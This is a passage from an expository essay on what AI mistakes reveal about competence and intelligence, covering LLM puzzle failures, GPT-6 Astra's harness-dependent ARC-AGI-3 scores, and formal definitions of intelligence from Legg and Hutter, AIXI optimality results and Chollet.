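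These excuses don't explain every failure. The Tower of Hanoi with eight disks takes only 255 moves, which fit easily into a model's output. One model in the original study solved it with five disks, which takes 31 moves, but failed a river puzzle that can be solved in 11. Later in 2025, Iñaki Dellibarda Varela and colleagues repeated both puzzles. Models still had trouble at around eight disks, even when they could solve the Tower of Hanoi a few moves at a time. But they solved river puzzles with more than a hundred pairs of people when a solution existed. So the reply was right about the impossible puzzles, but output limits explain only part of the models' trouble with the Tower of Hanoi.

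Later in 2025, another group solved a 20-disk puzzle, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without an error. For each move, their system gave the strategy to several fresh copies of a small language model and chose the answer by vote. This shows that models of the time could carry out the individual steps reliably with enough checking, but not that one model could have found the strategy and carried it out alone. The original study used models from early 2025 or before, so its scores are a poor guide to what models can do in 2026.

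### GPT-6 Astra's two scores

ARC-AGI-3 is a newer test made up of unfamiliar turn-based games that come without instructions, so the player must discover both the rules and the goal. ARC Prize, which runs the test, published *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* in September 2026. It reports that OpenAI's model scored at best 62.7 per cent with one harness (the software that connects a model to a test) and 99.9 per cent with another.

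The Standard harness lets the model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long histories. The table gives scores at several reasoning settings.

| Reasoning setting | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
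| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

As The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out, Astra did far better with the second harness and no extra reasoning than with the first harness and maximum reasoning. OpenAI had reported a similar effect for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). But the model matters too, since under the Standard harness Sol scored 7.8 per cent and Astra scored 62.7 per cent.

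Which score is fairer depends on the comparison. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models because it gives them all the same simple interface. The second harness seems closer to the human testers' conditions in one respect, because the testers, who had no notepad, kept their train of thought from one move to the next. Under the second harness, Astra at its maximum setting needed fewer actions than the median successful tester on 96 per cent of levels. Someone who saw only the lower score might have concluded that Astra could not work out many of the games.

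The lower score still measures how well the model chooses what to write down for later. That is a useful skill, and ARC Prize thinks a future general AI should manage with the Standard harness. Forgetting is a real failure if a test is meant to measure that skill, but if the test is meant to measure whether the model can discover a game's rules, forgetting makes that ability harder to show.

### Which excuses can be tested

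One could call any mistake a performance error. A page from Middlebury College describes the extreme case, in which one blames every wrong answer on a momentary lapse. This excuse is empty because no result could count against it.

An excuse is testable if it predicts what will happen under other conditions. If a player slipped, the mistake should rarely recur in similar positions. A player who slips in 1 per cent of such positions has about one chance in 9,000 of making three or more mistakes in ten of them. But recurrence rules out only a slip, because a lasting obstacle, such as a small working memory, can cause the same failure every time. Testing for such an obstacle requires removing it.

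| Mistake or low score | Excuse | Changed condition | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess experts miss a quick mate | A familiar solution distracts them | The familiar solution no longer works | They find the quick mate |
| Leela blunders in simple endgames | It has no time to search | It searches before moving | Most blunders disappear |
| KataGo loses its rings | It searches too little | It examines ten million positions per move | It still loses 72% of games |
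| GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% | It loses its reasoning between moves | The harness preserves its reasoning | It scores up to 99.9% |

The player must still work out the moves under the changed condition. A beginner who consults an engine plays excellent chess but shows no competence at it. Showing a Nim program the previous position, as Riis did, is a borderline case, because the program then has much less to calculate.

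When an excuse for a mistake fails, fewer explanations remain besides a lack of competence, though some other obstacle may still be responsible. This is a good reason to judge Kramnik and KataGo differently. Kramnik said he had never made such a mistake before, and he had decades of games to support a claim of competence. KataGo kept losing its rings even with far more time than it normally has. The excuse of a lapse would have failed for Kramnik too if he had overlooked the same mate in most of his games.

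Researchers can sometimes test an excuse for a program's mistakes by looking inside the program, as Millière and Rathkopf recommend. In small networks that learned addition, researchers found that the networks contained the general method before they could reliably solve new problems. A similar discovery could still excuse KataGo's mistakes as interference, if its network counted a ring's liberties correctly but another process overrode the count. Wang and colleagues found places in the network that respond to rings, but they did not find a correct count.

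## From skill at one game to intelligence in general

When Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov at chess, few people concluded that the computer was more intelligent than he was. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter point out in *Universal Intelligence* (2007) that Kasparov would still be a formidable player if the rules of chess changed, while Deep Blue would be useless until people reworked it.

Among people, skill at chess is some evidence of ability elsewhere, because nobody has a brain that can only play chess. Legg and Hutter warn that this inference can fail for machines. A program could get a respectable score on an IQ test by combining separate methods for number sequences, shapes and verbal analogies, yet be nearly useless at anything else. So we need a definition of intelligence that covers more than one game before we can say what a result in one game shows about a program's intelligence.

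### Legg and Hutter's measure

Legg and Hutter define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An environment is anything that receives the agent's actions and returns observations and rewards. A game of chess against a particular opponent, with a reward for winning, is one example. Their measure is

Υ(π) = the sum of 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ) over all environments μ in E.

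- π is the agent's policy.
- E is the set of all computable environments whose total reward never exceeds 1. An environment is computable if a program could calculate how likely each of its responses is.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the policy can expect in the environment μ.
- K(μ) is the complexity of the environment, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.

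Since there are infinitely many environments, they cannot all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter give simpler ones more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence. For example, after the numbers 2, 4, 6 and 8, most people expect 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives those four numbers but continues with 58.

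An intelligent choice can still turn out badly. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, a man lays out twenty banknotes and asks about each in turn, "Yes or no?" He hands over the note for each yes, except that he shoots anyone who says yes to the thirteenth. A person who has noticed that each yes has earned a note will say yes again and die, while someone who has missed the pattern may survive by luck. Environments like this belong to E too, but the exception makes them longer to describe, so they get less weight than similar environments without it.

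Legg and Hutter rank Deep Blue very low on this measure, below a simple learner that records which action has brought the most reward after each observation, repeats that action 90 per cent of the time and otherwise acts at random. Chess is only one of infinitely many environments, and not an especially simple one. If chess against a given opponent takes 1,000 bits to describe, going from losing every game to winning every game raises the score by at most 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10⁻³⁰¹. By this measure, a blunder at chess matters only as evidence of how the player would do in other environments.

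### How a change of weights reverses a ranking

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in. In a language with a built-in command for setting up a chessboard, chess has a short description. Legg and Hutter's weights therefore depend on the choice of reference machine, the computer that runs the descriptions.

Suppose there are only two environments, a board game and a maze, and two agents earn the rewards below. The last two columns give each agent's score on two reference machines. On machine 1, the board game takes 2 bits to describe and the maze takes 3, so their weights are 0.25 and 0.125. On machine 2, the lengths and weights are swapped.

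| Agent | Reward in the board game | Reward in the maze | Score on machine 1 | Score on machine 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.250 | 0.163 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.225 | 0.263 |

A is more intelligent on machine 1 and B on machine 2, although neither has changed. Legg and Hutter acknowledged that this can happen, but expected the effect to be minor for highly capable agents if the reference machine is simple. They knew of no elegant way to pick one machine as the right one.

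The measure is also hard to use in practice, because no program can calculate K for every environment. Legg and Veness (2011) concede in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* that building a practical test from it is not straightforward. Other researchers built a prototype of a universal test in which the player moves between cells while two characters, Good and Evil, leave behind positive and negative rewards respectively. Insa-Cabrera, Benacloch-Ayuso and Hernández-Orallo (2018) report in *On the influence of intelligence in (social) intelligence testing environments* that people usually scored about the same as relatively simple agents.

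One possible reason is that the test contained hardly any other agents to compete or cooperate with. Adding opponents would make it more like a game, but its difficulty would then depend on the opponents' intelligence, which is what the test is supposed to measure. Insa-Cabrera and colleagues discuss a proposed solution to this problem. It starts with very simple agents, lets them interact, replaces the unsuccessful ones and repeats the process, so that later generations face more capable agents.

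### Why no single environment can measure intelligence

Testing agents in a single rich environment does not avoid the need for weights when the environment and the agents are deterministic, meaning that they always respond in the same way to the same history. Alexander (2019) proves this in *Intelligence via ultrafilters*. For every agent A and every such environment, there is an agent B that earns exactly the same total reward there but ignores everything it observes.

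To prove this, suppose we record A's actions as it plays in the environment, and B then performs the same actions in the same order, whatever happens. The environment receives the same actions as before, so it gives the same rewards.

If a chess program always gives the same reply in the same position, someone who has memorised one win against it can repeat the moves and win again without knowing the rules. The trick fails once the program varies its play, so a tournament against many different opponents is a much better test of chess skill than a single repeated game.

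A player could still pass a more varied test with a gigantic table that lists a good action for every possible history. The philosopher Ned Block used such a machine to argue that intelligent behaviour does not prove intelligence. Legg and Hutter reply that how an agent works inside does not matter to them, so a table that succeeded in a huge range of environments would be intelligent by their definition. Alexander's agent B is different because it fails almost everywhere outside the environment for which someone wrote its list.

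### Whether any agent can be optimal everywhere

AIXI is Hutter's name for the agent with the highest possible score on Legg and Hutter's measure. It treats each environment's weight as its probability, discards every environment that its experience has ruled out, and takes the action with the highest expected reward across the rest. No program can carry out these calculations exactly, so AIXI is an ideal that nobody could build.

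In *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, Lattimore and Hutter (2011) asked whether an agent that starts with no knowledge of its environment could eventually become optimal. Let V\* be the value of the best possible policy from the agent's current situation and V the value of the agent's own policy. The agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if V\* − V tends to zero in every environment of a given class. It is weakly asymptotically optimal if the average of V\* − V over time tends to zero in each of those environments, so it can keep making serious mistakes forever as long as they become rare enough.

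Lattimore and Hutter proved that no agent is optimal in the strong sense across all deterministic computable environments. A machine with two buttons helps show why. Up always gives a reward of 0.5, and Down gives none. If an agent values each reward 1 per cent less than a reward one step earlier, it must at some point stop making long runs of Down presses to become optimal on this machine.

A second machine behaves identically up to that point, but after it, 28 presses of Down in a row unlock a reward of 1 for every later press of Down. A player who knew this could earn the equivalent of about 0.75 a step, even counting the unrewarded presses. The agent never presses Down enough times in a row to discover this, so it earns at most 0.5 a step. If it kept making such long runs, it would not be optimal on the first machine.

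No program that chooses its actions by fixed rules can meet the weak standard either. One can build an environment that runs a copy of the program and rewards every action except the one the program chooses. The program then earns nothing at any step, while a player who always chooses a different action earns 1 each time. The opponent that researchers trained against a frozen copy of KataGo is a much milder example of this.

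Later work has narrowed the result for the strong standard. Lattimore and Hutter considered agents whose history fully determines their actions. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) describes an inquisitive agent, Inq, that meets the strong standard in computable environments if it looks only a limited distance ahead. But Inq is not computable, and no computable policy, random or not, can meet the strong standard across all computable environments.

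These proofs assume that the agent must cope with every computable environment without knowing which one it is in. A chess player knows the rules, and Lattimore and Hutter note that when the environment and goal are known, the optimal policy is easy to construct apart from the computation it takes. *Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal* (Sunehag and Hutter, 2012) also describes agents that become optimal in any finite class of environments. The results therefore support the claim that no program can be optimal at everything, but they don't show that perfect play in chess or Go is impossible.

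Lattimore and Hutter doubt that their result is a serious obstacle even for general agents. The environment that defeats a program is about as complex as the program and has to be designed to make it fail, and the world does not generally seem to be built this way. They make an exception for environments that contain another learning agent, because these could lead to an endless race in complexity.

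Asymptotic optimality is also lenient in one respect. An agent that walks into an inescapable disaster counts as optimal afterwards because no action would be better, just as a player in a lost chess position can no longer blunder.

### What "optimal" means without agreed weights

Hutter had also proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) explains that no other agent can therefore do better than AIXI in one environment without doing worse in another. But Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that every policy is Pareto optimal across all computable environments, so this property does not set AIXI apart.

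However foolish a policy is, there is some environment in which it does better than any given rival. For example, a player who resigns every game on the first move must act differently from any other player in some situation. There is an environment that leads to that situation and then rewards only the resigner's action.

Leike and Hutter (2015) also show that an unlucky choice of reference machine can make AIXI behave very badly, and they call Legg and Hutter's measure "entirely subjective". *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) had described AIXI as "essentially uniquely defined", which is hard to maintain after this result. Hutter invented AIXI, so he is criticizing his own theory.

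Leike and Hutter show that every agent is optimal by the Pareto standard, which makes the standard useless for comparing players. With a fixed set of weights, AIXI is the best agent by definition. Their results therefore do not support the claim that no agent can be optimal, but nobody has found a neutral set of weights that would make an agent optimal without qualification.

AIXI is also an awkward ideal for games between equals. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, 2025) observe that the theory behind AIXI treats an agent's policy as separate from the world, although other players in that world may be trying to predict that policy. They extend the theory to agents that predict their own actions as well as their surroundings.

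### The no-free-lunch theorem

According to the no-free-lunch theorem, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997, all methods perform equally well on average over all possible problems. This seems to rule out general intelligence.

Suppose a game has four positions, and the right move in each is either Left or Right. There are 16 such games. A learner finds out the right move in three positions and has to guess the fourth. Two of the 16 games always fit what it has seen, one with Left as the right move in the fourth position and one with Right. If all 16 games are equally likely, every way of guessing is right half the time, including guessing Left after seeing Left three times.

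The usual reply is that real problems favour simple patterns, and the example also shows how much difference that would make. Suppose the two games in which the same move is correct everywhere each have a probability of 25 per cent, and the other 14 games share the remaining 50 per cent equally. After three Lefts, the fourth correct move is Left with a probability of 87.5 per cent, so a learner that expects simple patterns does much better than one that doesn't. Legg and Hutter give their critics this reply. Their measure gives simple environments more weight, so the theorem does not apply to it.

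The reply shows that some learners can be better than others on average, but only if the weights match the problems the learners will face. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects Legg and Hutter's use of Occam's razor to justify their definition. A preference for simplicity has worked well in science, which is some reason to think the world has simple regularities, but that success doesn't determine exactly how much more weight a simple environment should get.

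The theorem hardly applies to a single game such as chess. If it excused a player's mistakes, it would also imply that moving at random is as good as any other way of playing.

### Intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skill

François Chollet, an AI researcher who devised the first of the ARC tests, rejects the idea that skill measures intelligence at all. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill over a range of tasks. The definition takes account of three things:

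- *Priors*: what the system knows or assumes before it starts.
- *Experience*: how much practice it gets.
- *Generalisation difficulty*: how far the tasks differ from what it has practised.

Skill is only the product of this process. A system with unlimited practice or enough built-in knowledge can become highly skilled with little or no ability to generalise. *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence in humans and machines* (2022) summarises the measure as the speed of acquiring skills divided by the experience, knowledge and built-in structure required.

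Suppose a person and a program reach the same Go rating, the person after 10,000 games and the program after 10 million. If they began with equivalent knowledge, the person learned 1,000 times as efficiently and is far more intelligent by Chollet's standard, even though the two play equally well. Gaps of this size are realistic, since AlphaGo practised on more than 2,000 times as many games as Lee Sedol could have played.

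But before their first game, people can already count, recognise shapes and understand what it means to surround something, and teachers and books later save them from working everything out themselves. If this knowledge and teaching were worth another 9.99 million practice games, the person and the program in the example would be equally efficient, but nobody knows how many games they are worth. Two programs that start with the same knowledge and practise on the same games are much easier to compare, because the one that ends up stronger has made better use of what it was given.

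By this definition, a mistake is stronger evidence of a lack of intelligence if the player has had plenty of relevant practice. KataGo's first losses to the ring trap could be due to a lack of examples. Its losses after nine rounds of training against the trap are stronger evidence that it lacks intelligence.

GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 show how much a judgement of learning efficiency depends on what counts as experience. In its better setup, the model used few actions, which looks like very efficient learning if only actions in the game count as experience. That measure leaves out everything the model learned in training, as well as the testers' years of playing other games.

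### Objections to Chollet's definition

*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a paper written as a dialogue, accepts that efficient learning is a manifestation of intelligence but doubts that it captures the whole intuitive notion. One speaker also asks what "efficiency" means, since a program that learns from few games could need far more computing than one that learns from many.

Legg and Hutter had already argued in 2007 against making computing resources part of the definition of intelligence. They say we would not call a rat more intelligent than a person just because it could learn and solve problems equally well with a smaller brain. Their objection does not extend to counting experience, since their own measure rewards agents that learn quickly from what they observe.

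Another difficulty is comparing learners at different stages. Legg and Hutter ask whether a young child is as intelligent as an adult. The child may adapt faster but makes errors in reasoning that an adult would avoid. People seem to use the word "intelligence" for both the rate of learning and present ability. If it meant only the rate of learning, a master who could no longer learn anything new would have none, even while still winning every game, and a brilliant beginner would have none yet if it meant only present ability. A game result mostly reflects present ability.

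Chollet's measure also has the problem of weights. He defines intelligence relative to a scope of tasks, and recommends comparing general AI with human intelligence, with both starting from similar knowledge. This is sensible if the goal is to build machines that can do what humans do, but a different scope could produce a different ranking.

### Whether "more intelligent" is an order

In a total order, one of any two players is more intelligent or they are equal, and the comparisons never form a cycle. A partial order also has no cycles but leaves some pairs unranked. Or "more intelligent" may have no fixed meaning until someone specifies a purpose.

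The main attraction of a total order is that any two agents can be compared. Any measure that assigns each agent a single number produces a total order, and Legg and Hutter count this as an advantage of their measure. Alexander obtains a total order without numbers by treating environments as voters. Each environment counts as a vote for the agent that earns more reward in it, however small the margin.

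Simple majority voting can fail to produce a consistent ranking. If three environments rank three agents A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two votes to one. Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem implies that with finitely many voters and at least three candidates, any voting rule that meets a few reasonable conditions makes one voter a dictator. Here that would mean judging intelligence by a single environment, which Alexander's lemma rules out.

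With infinitely many environments, a free ultrafilter can prevent these cycles. It is a rule that labels every set of environments as winning or losing. Exactly one of any set and its complement is winning, no set with only one environment is winning, and the overlap of two winning sets is also winning. If A does better than B on one winning set and B does better than C on another, then A does better than C on their overlap, which is also a winning set, so cycles cannot arise.

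Mathematicians have proved that free ultrafilters exist but that nobody can write one down, so the method can't settle any actual comparison. The ranking of two agents can also depend on which ultrafilter is chosen. Alexander sees this as an advantage, because different ultrafilters may measure different kinds of intelligence.

A partial order avoids arbitrary weights by ranking one agent as more intelligent than another only if it does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. In the example with the board game and the maze, A and B are then unranked, but both are above an agent that earns 0.4 and 0.1. Leaving A and B unranked seems right, since the evidence points both ways. However, Leike and Hutter's result means that across all computable environments no agent is above any other, so even a grandmaster isn't above someone who always resigns. The partial order is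 therefore useful only after someone has decided which environments matter.

That decision is the reason to define intelligence relative to a purpose. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* remarks that nobody would want to ride in a car driven by AIXI, which would start with no knowledge of roads, though Google's driving system would do worse than AIXI at anything unrelated to driving. In Alexander's example, one agent stops as soon as it has earned a reward of 1, while another carries on and may receive larger rewards or heavy punishments. Which agent is more intelligent depends on one's attitude to risk.

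Comparisons of intelligence that depend on a purpose need not all be matters of taste, because many purposes can give the same ranking. In the example above, A ranks above B only if the board game gets more than 60 per cent of the total weight, so people who all give it less than that will agree that B is more intelligent, even if they disagree about the exact weight. Similarly, Kasparov ranks above Deep Blue for almost any purpose broader than playing chess, while either Kasparov or a great mathematician could rank higher, depending on the purpose.
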